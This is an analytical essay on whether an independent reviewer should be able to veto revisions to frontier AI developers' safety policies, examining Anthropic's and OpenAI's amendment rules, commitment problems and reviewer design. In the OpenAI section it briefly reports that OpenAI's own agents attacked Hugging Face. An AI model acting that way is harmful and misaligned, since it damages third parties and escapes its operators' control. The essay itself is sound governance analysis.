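# Independent third-party review of changes to frontier AI developers' safety policies

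## How developers change their safety policies today

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. Its safety policy is a public document that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Companies also call this document a framework or a responsible scaling policy. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have since published their own. The policies began as voluntary commitments, but according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, they served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

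Each company can still revise its safety policy on its own authority. One remedy would be to give a non-governmental reviewer, independent of the developer, the power to stop a revision from taking effect. How much this veto would change depends on how companies revise their policies now and whether any of them already needs outside approval.

### One commitment and three kinds of review

In most safety policies, the developer names capabilities that would make a model dangerous. For each one, it explains how it will check for the capability and promises certain safeguards or procedures once a model has it.

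Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, an account of the dangers its models pose and its reasons for continuing to develop and deploy them. The public version omits some confidential or hazardous material. If a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted", Anthropic must send a fuller version to at least one outside reviewer and ask for published comments within 30 days.

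A report counts as significantly redacted if its public readers could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with Anthropic's conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research and development (R&D). That threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace its entire staff of research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a major reason.

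Doubling the pace of progress means making as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the baseline rate. For example, if computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, the "effective scaleup" is 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a developer that achieved an 81-fold scaleup in one year would have doubled its pace. Anthropic compares the pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has observed without such help. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

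Outsiders can review a commitment like this in three ways. A compliance reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed it, for example whether the report reached a suitable reviewer on time. An adequacy reviewer judges whether the commitment is good enough, for example whether one reviewer suffices or whether a doubled pace is too late a trigger. A change reviewer judges whether Anthropic may alter the commitment, for example by raising the threshold. The change reviewer compares the policy in force with its proposed replacement, and could often do so without testing a model.

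A developer can comply fully with a policy that it weakened the week before, and it can resolve a breach by amending the rule it broke. When Anthropic replaced the first version of its policy in October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished its latest round of model evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. According to Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the new version clarified how to measure the interval between evaluations and lengthened it to six months. Anthropic said the shorter deadline had produced rushed, poorer tests, which may well be right. A compliance reviewer would have recorded only the missed deadline. Assessing the longer interval would have required a change review, which nobody outside the company had the authority to conduct.

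METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the R&D section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report with access to a private version and other confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that METR used the private report's figures to calculate an acceleration factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. METR was judging a risk assessment rather than the policy's wording, so its work is closest to adequacy review. When the factor is this close to the threshold,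 though, small choices in the wording can decide whether a duty applies.

Anthropic reworded this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. On 9 November it published an assessment that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The next day it said in a securities filing that it had determined the threshold was met. Zinner reports that Anthropic based this determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. It is unclear whether such a forecast makes any existing model "highly capable" and so triggers the duty of outside review. Under the policy, a member of Anthropic's staff makes such judgement calls.

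### Anthropic's amendment procedure, step by step

The Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of implementing the policy. Under the amendment rule, which takes up three sentences of a 21-page document, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy. The same two people approve Risk Reports and decide what follows from them for development and deployment, so the people who draft revisions to the policy are the ones whose decisions it constrains.

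The board of directors then approves the change "in consultation with the LTBT", the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust is a body of trustees whose special class of shares will let it elect a majority of Anthropic's board, as Reuters explained in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The rule does not specify what consultation involves. It sets no minimum time for the trustees to consider a draft, does not require Anthropic to publish their advice, and does not prevent the board from approving a change to which they object.

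Anthropic only has to consult the trust about changes to the policy, but it needs the trust's approval for some decisions made under the policy. The trust must approve the choice of outside reviewers. The trust and the board must both explicitly approve any Risk Report whose case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little to the dangers other companies' models already create.

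After the board approves a revision, Anthropic must publish the new text "prior to or on its effective date" and record the differences in a change log. Anthropic can therefore publish a revision on the day it takes effect, without advance notice to the public. The rule does not require Anthropic to give reasons, hold a comment period or reply to objections. Anthropic often gives reasons anyway, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) included a section on how the policy had changed since the previous report, though those changes were already in force by then.

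Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety policy, effective from 8 July 2026, appears to be the current one, since Zinner still linked to it on 12 November. It is the ninth version since September 2023 and the fifth in less than five months. Anthropic's policy page offers redlines, which are copies with the changes marked, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. The page lists none for versions 2.0 and 3.0, the two largest revisions and so the hardest for a reader to compare unaided.

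Anthropic also decides how to describe each revision. It presented version 3.1 on that page as two "minor updates" that did not significantly change the policy's substance. In the change log attached to the policy, it described the revision similarly but added that the new definition of the R&D threshold involved "some substantive changes" to match the company's underlying intent. Anthropic also classed version 2.2, of May 2025, as minor. Until then, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control from the attackers its security standard had to stop. Version 2.2 amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. The company argued that its threat models did not call for protection against either group. This report defines a weakening as a revision that removes, narrows, delays or makes conditional a protection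 in the policy in force. The edit meets that definition even if the company's argument is correct, because the standard covered fewer attackers afterwards.

Other revisions have had mixed effects on oversight. In version 3.2, Anthropic strengthened outside scrutiny by letting the trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 required the company to disclose, at a high level, when it redacts a public Risk Report. But it also reduced the guaranteed readership of the fully unredacted report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, which Anthropic attributed to its growth and the sensitivity of some material. The new version also confirmed that different outside reviewers may each read a different part. Anyone voting yes or no on version 3.4 as a whole would have had to accept or reject the disclosure requirement and the smaller readership together.

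Anthropic sets dated goals for improving security, alignment and safeguards in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. It calls these public goals rather than hard commitments and says it will strive not to lower a goal merely because it cannot reach it. The policy sets no approval procedure for changing the Roadmap, though the board and the trust receive copies. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives goals that the company has completed or "meaningfully modified". One archived goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks as good as the combined efforts of outside bounty hunters. Anthropic marked it complete on 6 October 2026 and removed it from the Roadmap on 19 October. Nothing suggests that Anthropic weakened this goal, but it could use the same process to remove a goal that it had simply made easier.

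Anthropic addresses the requirements of SB 53, California's statute on frontier AI, in a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The blogger thezvi criticises this practice in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as one submission for the law and another "for real". A reviewer with power over only the Responsible Scaling Policy would have no say over the compliance framework, which is the document with legal force.

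### The rules at other developers

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 edition, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and the CEO or someone the CEO designates makes the decision. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI has committed to consider at least once a year whether the framework is still sufficient.

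Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI say less about how they amend their frameworks. In the editions published in 2025, all three companies expect to revise their frameworks as the science changes, and none lets an outside body decide on the revisions. Developers replace these documents quickly, so the last two rows of the table are a guide to the companies' practice and may not match their wording in late 2026.

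| Developer and edition | Who proposes | Who approves | Notice | What outsiders may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust | New text public by its effective date, with a change log | Trustees give advice; nobody outside can refuse |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Company staff; the internal Safety Advisory Group recommends | CEO or delegate; the board can reverse | No fixed period in advance | No part in the decision |
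| Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, 2025 editions | The company | The company | No fixed period in advance | No part in the decision |

Statutes add some duties to publish changes, SB 53 among them, but publication comes after the company has made up its mind.

### Anthropic's version 3.0

The largest revision so far came on 24 February 2026. Until then, Anthropic's policy centred on a promise about its own conduct. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly promised that it would train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe only once its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. The idea dated from 2023, when Anthropic defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. According to GovAI, the company undertook to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The promise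 did not depend on what other companies did, except that a footnote in the second generation of the policy reserved Anthropic's right to lower the requirements if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent protection.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) reorganized the policy to separate what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The current version keeps that structure. For each dangerous capability, one column gives Anthropic's own plan and another gives "ambitious industry-wide recommendations", which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally.

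The columns differ clearly in the row on novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying threat pathways and share recommendations with policymakers. The standard in the industry column is a strong argument that the model would not make even well-resourced attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Meeting it would probably require security at about the fourth of the five levels that RAND, a research institute, has defined for protecting model weights. Under the older scheme, Anthropic would have had to reach the safeguards it thought adequate before continuing. The more demanding standard is now advice to all developers, including Anthropic.

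What remains of the pause is in an appendix on competitors, and it applies in two situations:

- Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
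- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then delay as needed until it matches or exceeds those competitors' overall reduction of risk.

If a single competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

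Together, these conditions do not cover the case in which at least one serious rival is close behind or ahead and has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it rewrote the policy for this situation. It argues that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Critics, including thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that the company had broken promises people had relied on.

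The rewrite also changed how missing evidence affects the decision to proceed. Since October 2024, the policy had required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a dangerous threshold, so a lack of evidence about the model counted against proceeding. Under the competitor appendix, Anthropic must delay only when it has clear or strong evidence about other companies. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies, so a lack of evidence about competitors now tends to leave it free to proceed.

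Anthropic added obligations in the same revision, including the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. The reports give outsiders much more to challenge than a threshold alone does. Five weeks later, version 3.1 stated explicitly that the company may pause in circumstances the appendix does not cover, and the company now says it would strongly consider doing so. A reader who cares mainly about transparency could fairly call version 3.0 an improvement, but it still meets the definition of a weakening because it made a largely unconditional protection conditional.

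Anthropic's announcement (2026) is dated the day the new policy took effect. The change log describes the revision in one sentence as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to the announcement for the reasoning. Anthropic has not had to disclose what the trustees advised. The revision was fully compatible with the company's own amendment rule.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI adopted a conditional policy earlier and in fewer steps. It published the first version of its framework, labelled a beta, in December 2023. Under it, OpenAI would score each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It would deploy only models that scored medium or lower after safeguards, and continue developing only those that scored high or lower.

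In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its Preparedness Framework with a second edition. The new edition kept two capability levels, High and Critical. It requires safeguards before deployment at the High level, and during development as well at the Critical level. It also removed persuasion from the tracked categories and added a clause about competitors' conduct. If another frontier developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

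OpenAI's clause imposes a duty that the company may reduce if a rival behaves badly. Anthropic's appendix imposes a duty to delay only if rivals are absent or behave well. As written, OpenAI's clause is stricter, because the company must establish that a rival has behaved badly before it can do less. In both cases, however, the company itself decides whether the conditions are met.

The clause also affects how a veto should be designed. Reducing safeguards under the clause counts as applying the framework, so OpenAI could require weaker safeguards in cybersecurity, for example, without changing the text. A reviewer who could veto only changes to the text could have blocked the clause when OpenAI added it in April 2025, but could not block later reductions made under it.

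In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework, after its own agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It is unclear whether OpenAI has since published the new text, or what will become of the clause on competitors. An announcement alone does not amend a policy, which stays in force until a new version validly replaces it.

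### Whether an outsider can refuse a revision

None of the five developers is known to let an outsider refuse a revision. Anthropic has fairly elaborate arrangements for outside scrutiny, but they are not known to include this power. About once a year, it commissions a third party to check whether it followed its policy's main procedural commitments, and the policy limits that check to procedure. External reviewers of its Risk Reports may publish their disagreements, subject to confidentiality. Outsiders therefore review compliance and, at least in part, adequacy.

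Newer arrangements also leave changes to a safety policy with the developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive reports that the company has begun work with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access inside a developer (Amodei, 2026). His outline for legislation has five headings: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improving AI, and the pace of the frontier. None of them covers who may change a safety policy. In its own policy, Anthropic expects that third parties would best decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate, and suggests that independent bodies might enforce standards by voluntary means in the meantime. Such bodies would judge a developer's arguments about its systems, but revisions to the developer's own commitments would still go to its board.

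The trust is the closest to an exception. Its trustees can elect most of the board, which may well make the board reluctant to ignore their advice on a revision. But replacing directors over a disputed paragraph would be slow and drastic, and the revision would take effect in the meantime. Employees have even less power. Anthropic staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company undertakes to investigate and to protect them from retaliation. However, the channel is for reporting noncompliance, and the company can't breach a commitment that the board has properly removed.

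## What a veto is meant to fix, and how developers might respond

People outside a developer act on the promises in its safety policy. Some take jobs there, and Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came because they associated the company with some responsible practice. Legislators have modelled statutes on the policies, and they may ask less of companies that seem to have bound themselves already. When a developer withdraws a promise, these people cannot undo what they did because of it. Since they know the developer can withdraw a promise without anyone else's consent, they have little reason to rely on any that would be burdensome to keep.

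### The commitment problem

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why people can gain by giving up a choice. One of his examples was the corporation's "right" to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign contracts, because it would keep its promises only as long as they suited it.

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a planner can run into similar trouble without acting in bad faith. Suppose a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain and announces that it will never build dams there. If people build houses anyway, protecting them becomes sensible, so the government builds the dams. People foresee this and build the houses. The government chooses well at each step and still gets the outcome it wanted to avoid. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent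 because it is the best plan when it is made but not when the time comes to carry it out.

A developer can sincerely promise to pause AI development if its safeguards are not ready. But by the time the promise applies, the developer has paid for the model, customers are waiting and a rival may be weeks behind. Amending the policy may then look better than keeping it, even to people who care about safety. If others expect this, the promise loses much of its effect before it applies. For example, a rival that would have paused alongside the developer won't do so if it expects the developer to amend the policy.

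Anthropic loosened its pause commitment long before dropping it. According to GovAI, the first version of the policy already had an escape clause about rivals, but it allowed the company to relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version no longer required an emergency. GovAI says many people still thought the commitment was binding, and Anthropic failed to correct them.

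A veto would let a developer change its safety commitments only with the approval of a reviewer who faces no pressure from customers or competitors. Central banks offer a rough parallel. The economist Kenneth Rogoff argued in 1985 that a government tempted to inflate could do better by handing monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. He also found that the banker should not care only about inflation, because someone has to respond to unexpected economic shocks. A reviewer who rejected every weakening of a safety policy would make a similar mistake, because the developer could not loosen the policy even when unexpected circumstances justified it.

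### The case against binding a developer

The most detailed defence of version 3.0 comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led its development, as GovAI notes. He speaks for himself rather than for Anthropic, and he is partly criticising his own work, since he helped to devise this kind of policy in 2023. He had hoped that the policies would make companies work urgently on safeguards, try out practices that governments could later require, and build a shared understanding of the risks. These aims did not depend on an unbreakable promise, because the prospect of embarrassment would be enough, and he never counted on a company pausing alone.

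Karnofsky thinks the early commitments rested on poor forecasts. He overestimated how much tests would reveal about a model's dangers, and how willing policymakers would be to treat AI as dangerous until proven safe. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects developers to spend a long time in this "grey zone", and a company that paused on entering it would have little evidence to persuade others.

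He also describes how the old commitments affected work inside the company. He credits one of them with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons than they otherwise would have been, because many teams with other priorities knew that the company had publicly set this goal. The next level of safeguards implied security against state-backed attackers, which he saw no way to reach within about two years without halting or nearly halting development. Staff could gamble on long shots, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the capabilities that would trigger the requirement, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. He also worries that the focus on preventing theft of model weights drew effort away from ordinary security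 work that would have helped against more kinds of attack.

Karnofsky also does not think that a lone pause by Anthropic would necessarily make the world safer. Some companies not far behind the frontier would treat it as an opportunity, and the pause would probably help them raise money and recruit. Anthropic would look alarmist, and governments might become less inclined to act. He accepts that pausing alone could be right in some circumstances, but has very little confidence that anyone can specify them in advance.

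These arguments are stronger objections to a rigid promise than to a reviewer. Karnofsky wants it to be hard to change a good policy for bad reasons, without making every policy hard to change for any reason, and a reviewer with a sensible test would have the same aim. He adds that revision was never easy, since he began pushing for version 3.0 a year before it appeared. But that difficulty was internal to the company, so outsiders could not see it or count on it lasting.

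GovAI initially reacted badly to version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy but later became more positive. It saw three options for Anthropic. The company could keep the pause commitment and honour it, falling behind its rivals. It could keep the commitment and invoke the escape clause, which would give it an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why and add other measures. GovAI preferred the third option because it thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep.

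With an outside reviewer, the promise could have stayed in force until the reviewer accepted the reasons for dropping it. If those reasons are as good as GovAI believes, the reviewer might well have accepted most of them and asked for something in return. GovAI lists measures that Anthropic could have promised with a fairly small burden, including minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals and board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level.

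GovAI still had concerns. It thought Anthropic had become more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because admitting such risks in a published report would provoke less public reaction than breaking a promise to pause. It also feared that other companies would weaken their own policies in the same way without adopting the new transparency measures. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by then, many modelled on Anthropic's.

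Critics disagreed about what Anthropic had given up. Some complained that the company had made its pause commitment look more binding than it was, while others argued that the commitment had been stronger than the company now suggested. A change reviewer would have had to determine what the existing policy promised before deciding whether Anthropic could withdraw it, which would at least have given readers an independent account of the old promise.

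The argument from poor forecasts also applies to version 3.0, which relied on a forecast that sufficient regulation was unlikely. By late November 2026, the Democrats had won sweeping victories in the midterm elections and some lawmakers were discussing a Senate committee on AI policy, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. President Trump still opposed broad restrictions, so the forecast may yet prove right. But a developer that decides alone can act on a forecast that suits it and need not revisit it when circumstances change.

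The company can also influence whether the forecast comes true. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI says that Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. It would have overridden certain state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. If Bullock is right, a reviewer should hesitate to accept that the absence of regulation is outside the company's control and leaves it no choice.

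Karnofsky's point about internal pressure is harder to answer, because a veto could make that pressure worse. A company that cannot rewrite a threshold has more reason to find that its model falls just short of it. METR's estimate of 1.97 against Anthropic's threshold of 2 shows that a small difference can decide whether a model reaches a threshold. A veto over changes to the policy's text would therefore work best alongside an outside check on the company's findings about whether its models reach the thresholds.

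### Weighing the errors

An illustrative model helps to show what the disagreement turns on. It covers only proposed weakenings, and it treats each one as either justified or unjustified, leaving aside how a reviewer would tell them apart. The quantities are:

- *p*, the share of proposed weakenings that are justified
- *a*, the rate at which the reviewer wrongly blocks justified ones
- *b*, the rate at which the reviewer wrongly passes unjustified ones
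- *H*, the harm averted by a correct block
- *C*, the cost of a wrong block
- *D*, the cost of delay, which every proposal incurs

The net value of the veto, per proposed weakening, is then:

(1 − p)(1 − b)H − p·a·C − D

This example uses p = 0.6, a = 0.2, b = 0.3, H = 10, C = 8 and D = 0.5. These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Correct blocks add 0.4 × 0.7 × 10 = 2.8. Wrong blocks subtract 0.6 × 0.2 × 8 = 0.96 and delay subtracts 0.5, which leaves a net benefit of 1.34. The veto is worth having in this case even though most of the weakenings are justified. The table changes one assumption at a time, or the reviewer's two error rates together.

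| Case | Values changed | Net value per proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | None | 1.34 |
| Reviewer blocks half of the justified changes | a = 0.5 | −0.10 |
| A correct block averts half as much harm | H = 5 | −0.06 |
| Reviewer approves everything | a = 0, b = 1 | −0.50 |
| Reviewer refuses everything | a = 1, b = 0 | −1.30 |

With the other values held at their starting points, the veto stops being worthwhile once the reviewer blocks about 48 per cent of justified changes, or once about 76 per cent of proposals are justified. Karnofsky argues that early commitments rested on poor forecasts, which would make *p* high, and that outdated rules distort safety work, which would make *C* high. He also argues that a lone pause does little to reduce total risk, which would make *H* low, at least for commitments to pause. *H* could still be high for a promise to publish risk reports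 or submit to outside testing, which a developer can keep without falling far behind. The case for a veto may therefore be stronger for those promises than for commitments to pause.

The formula omits what happens before the first review. A developer that foresees a veto may write a weaker policy to begin with, and the protection lost must be subtracted from the veto's total gain. If the developer proposed five weakenings while the veto lasted, the veto would gain 1.34 for each, or 6.7 in total, and a first policy that was weaker by more than 6.7 would wipe out the benefit. This worry is realistic, because Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy in 2023 had he expected people to treat later loosening as dishonourable. A formal veto would presumably have made him more cautious still.

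A veto can also help by deterrence, because a developer may not propose a change that it expects the reviewer to reject. Suppose there are ten possible weakenings, six justified and four not, and the veto deters three of the unjustified ones. The formula gives a total of −6.1 for the seven that reach the reviewer, since six of them are justified. But the three deterred changes would have done 30 units of harm, so the veto's true value is 23.9. Anyone who judged the reviewer only by its decisions would wrongly conclude that the veto did more harm than good and would end it.

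A veto could also create false reassurance. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, quoted by Common Dreams, warn that approving AI models case by case could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". They were writing about the regulation of models, but the same concern applies to changes in safety policies. An unjustified weakening of a policy may attract less criticism if a reviewer has approved it than if the company made the change alone.

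### Vague drafting and withdrawal

The simplest way for a developer to weaken its first policy is to make it vague. Suppose one policy promises not to deploy a model above a certain threshold until an outside team has spent 30 days trying and failing to steal its weights, and another promises "security appropriate to the risk". Replacing the first promise with the second would weaken the policy, so a reviewer could block it. But if the developer starts with the second promise, it can later cut its security without changing the policy, and there would be no change for the reviewer to block.

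Anthropic's record gives some reason to expect this. GovAI observes that the company never clearly defined the higher safeguards it had promised under the old policy, whereas its Roadmap, whose goals are not hard commitments, sets concrete near-term targets. The company was more specific when its goals were not binding, though this is only one case, and distant safeguards are difficult to define anyway.

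A possible remedy is to set minimum content rules. For each dangerous capability, a policy would have to state the threshold, the tests and their frequency, the safeguards, the stage by which they must be in place, and what the developer will do if the safeguards are late. The reviewer would reject a first policy that left any of these out. The reviewer would check only for completeness, so a developer could still choose a threshold that critics found far too high, but the critics would be able to see the threshold and object to it.

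If the veto covered the policy already in force when the veto began, the developer could not write a vaguer one first. Where a promise was ambiguous, the reviewer could adopt the reading that favours the public, much as courts often read an unclear contract term against the party that drafted it. Developers should probably also be free to publish ambitious goals outside the veto. Otherwise the rules would discourage demanding but achievable targets, the kind Karnofsky thinks worked best. The minimum content rules would stop a company from moving everything outside the veto.

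A developer can also withdraw from the scheme. If it joined voluntarily and may leave at any time, it can do so as soon as the reviewer refuses a revision, then adopt the revision immediately. It will stay only if it would lose more by leaving than it would gain from the disputed weakening of its policy.

The main remedy for withdrawal is a notice period during which the last approved policy stays in force. Its length should depend on how long a commercial lead lasts. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a large part of a lead of several months. If leads typically last that long, a developer could wait out 30 days' notice without losing much, but 12 months' notice would outlast most of the advantage it hoped to gain by leaving. The scheme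 could also treat withdrawal as a weakening that needs the reviewer's consent, or offer members benefits such as access to certain customers or cheaper insurance.

Fewer developers will join if it is harder to leave. A fixed term would be a reasonable compromise. A developer might accept the veto for two or three years, with no right to leave early and no obligation to renew. An exception for emergencies would make the term easier to accept.

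### Rivals' conduct

A developer may also tell the reviewer that a rival has weaker safeguards, and that keeping its own safeguards would only let the rival take the lead. This is the hardest response to deal with because it may be true. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both called for shared rules, partly for this reason.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. He said that common safety standards and limits on the speed of AI progress would require coordination between companies, some of it "legally challenging" without government support. Nine days later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting "for better collective action".

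On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further and proposed that developers commit to common limits on developing more capable models, which they would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The Straits Times reported that he did not say what the first limit should be or when it should apply. A day later, Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) found no signed agreement and no public response from other developers.

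Both companies returned to the subject on 30 November. Anthropic's chief executive said voluntary measures were not enough and only legislation could secure broad compliance, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* offered a starting point for shared safety standards, but also credited competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

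Such statements are weak evidence by themselves, since both companies could benefit from rules that restrain their rivals. Comparing what Anthropic asks of everyone with what it does alone is more informative. It proposes a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor, but its own voluntary wait is 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Anthropic may think a longer wait would put it too far behind rivals that do nothing, or it may simply be easier to ask for a long wait than to adopt one.

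Anthropic has also delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January, by six weeks or more. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check the new one, but adds that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The competitive disadvantage is therefore probably real, but not so large that a developer can never hold back alone. A reviewer should ask how far a particular safeguard would set the developer back, and for how long, rather than accept competition as a general excuse.

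The developer could be required to name the rival, provide evidence that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and show that it is proposing to give up no more than necessary. The reviewer could then suspend the commitment for a fixed period, after which the commitment would apply again unless the developer provided new evidence. The developer and reviewer might still disagree about the facts, because developers know little about one another's safeguards.

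Several developers could reduce the problem by adopting vetoes together. Each would sign a commitment that took effect only once enough others had signed, so that none would be bound alone. The required number should be lower than the total, for example four of the five largest developers, so that no single company could block the arrangement by staying out. In June Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same, which Tech Trenches called a pledge that "never has to be kept", since one rival would always refuse.

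A joint veto would also be easier to agree on than a common limit. Pachocki would base his limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide each word into more pieces than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per piece and would make them look closer to any fixed limit than they were on a naive comparison. Change reviewers do not need a common scale, because they compare each developer's new policy with its old one. The developers would not have to agree on how fast to proceed, either. That might ease the legal difficulty over coordination, though a promise among competitors not to relax their policies could still raise questions under competition law.

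Joint vetoes would hold each company to its existing promises, so a developer with a strict policy would give up more freedom than one that had promised little. This is another reason the scheme would need minimum content rules, which might have to require some common safeguards as well as common headings. Once the vetoes were in force, no member could weaken its policy without a reviewer's consent, so a developer that wanted to cite a rival's falling standards would usually have to point to a company outside the scheme.

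## Which changes the reviewer would decide, and by what test

A reviewer that had to approve every edit to a safety policy would spend much of its time approving corrections of typing errors. But if the developer chose which edits to submit, it could hold back important ones. Someone therefore has to sort the edits before the reviewer judges them, and the reviewer needs a test for judging edits that could reduce protection.

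### Sorting revisions

A new version of a policy often contains several kinds of change, so it makes sense to sort the changes clause by clause. Anthropic's policy provides an example of each kind.

| Class | Effect of the change | Example | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical | Nobody would act differently because of it | Typing and formatting corrections in version 3.4 | Checks it after publication |
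| Clarifying | States a meaning the old text already had | Version 3.1 says Anthropic may pause even where the policy does not require it | Confirms the label |
| Strengthening | Adds or widens a protection | Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve outside reviewers | Confirms the label |
| Weakening | Removes, narrows, delays or makes conditional a protection | Version 2.2 excludes more insiders from a security standard | Applies the test |
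| Mixed | Does some of both | Version 3.4 requires disclosure of redactions but shows the full report to fewer staff | Separates the parts and tests those that weaken |

Clarifying changes cause the most trouble. If the old wording reasonably allowed a stricter reading and the new wording rules it out, the developer has weakened its promise, whatever it intended. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set the threshold for automated research at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. After readers asked for clearer language, Anthropic acknowledged that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or researchers' productivity, and it chose the pace of progress in version 3.1 (2026). Doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the pace, so models would probably have met the threshold sooner under the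 productivity reading. That reading was rather strained, but Anthropic should not have been the only judge of whether it was reasonable.

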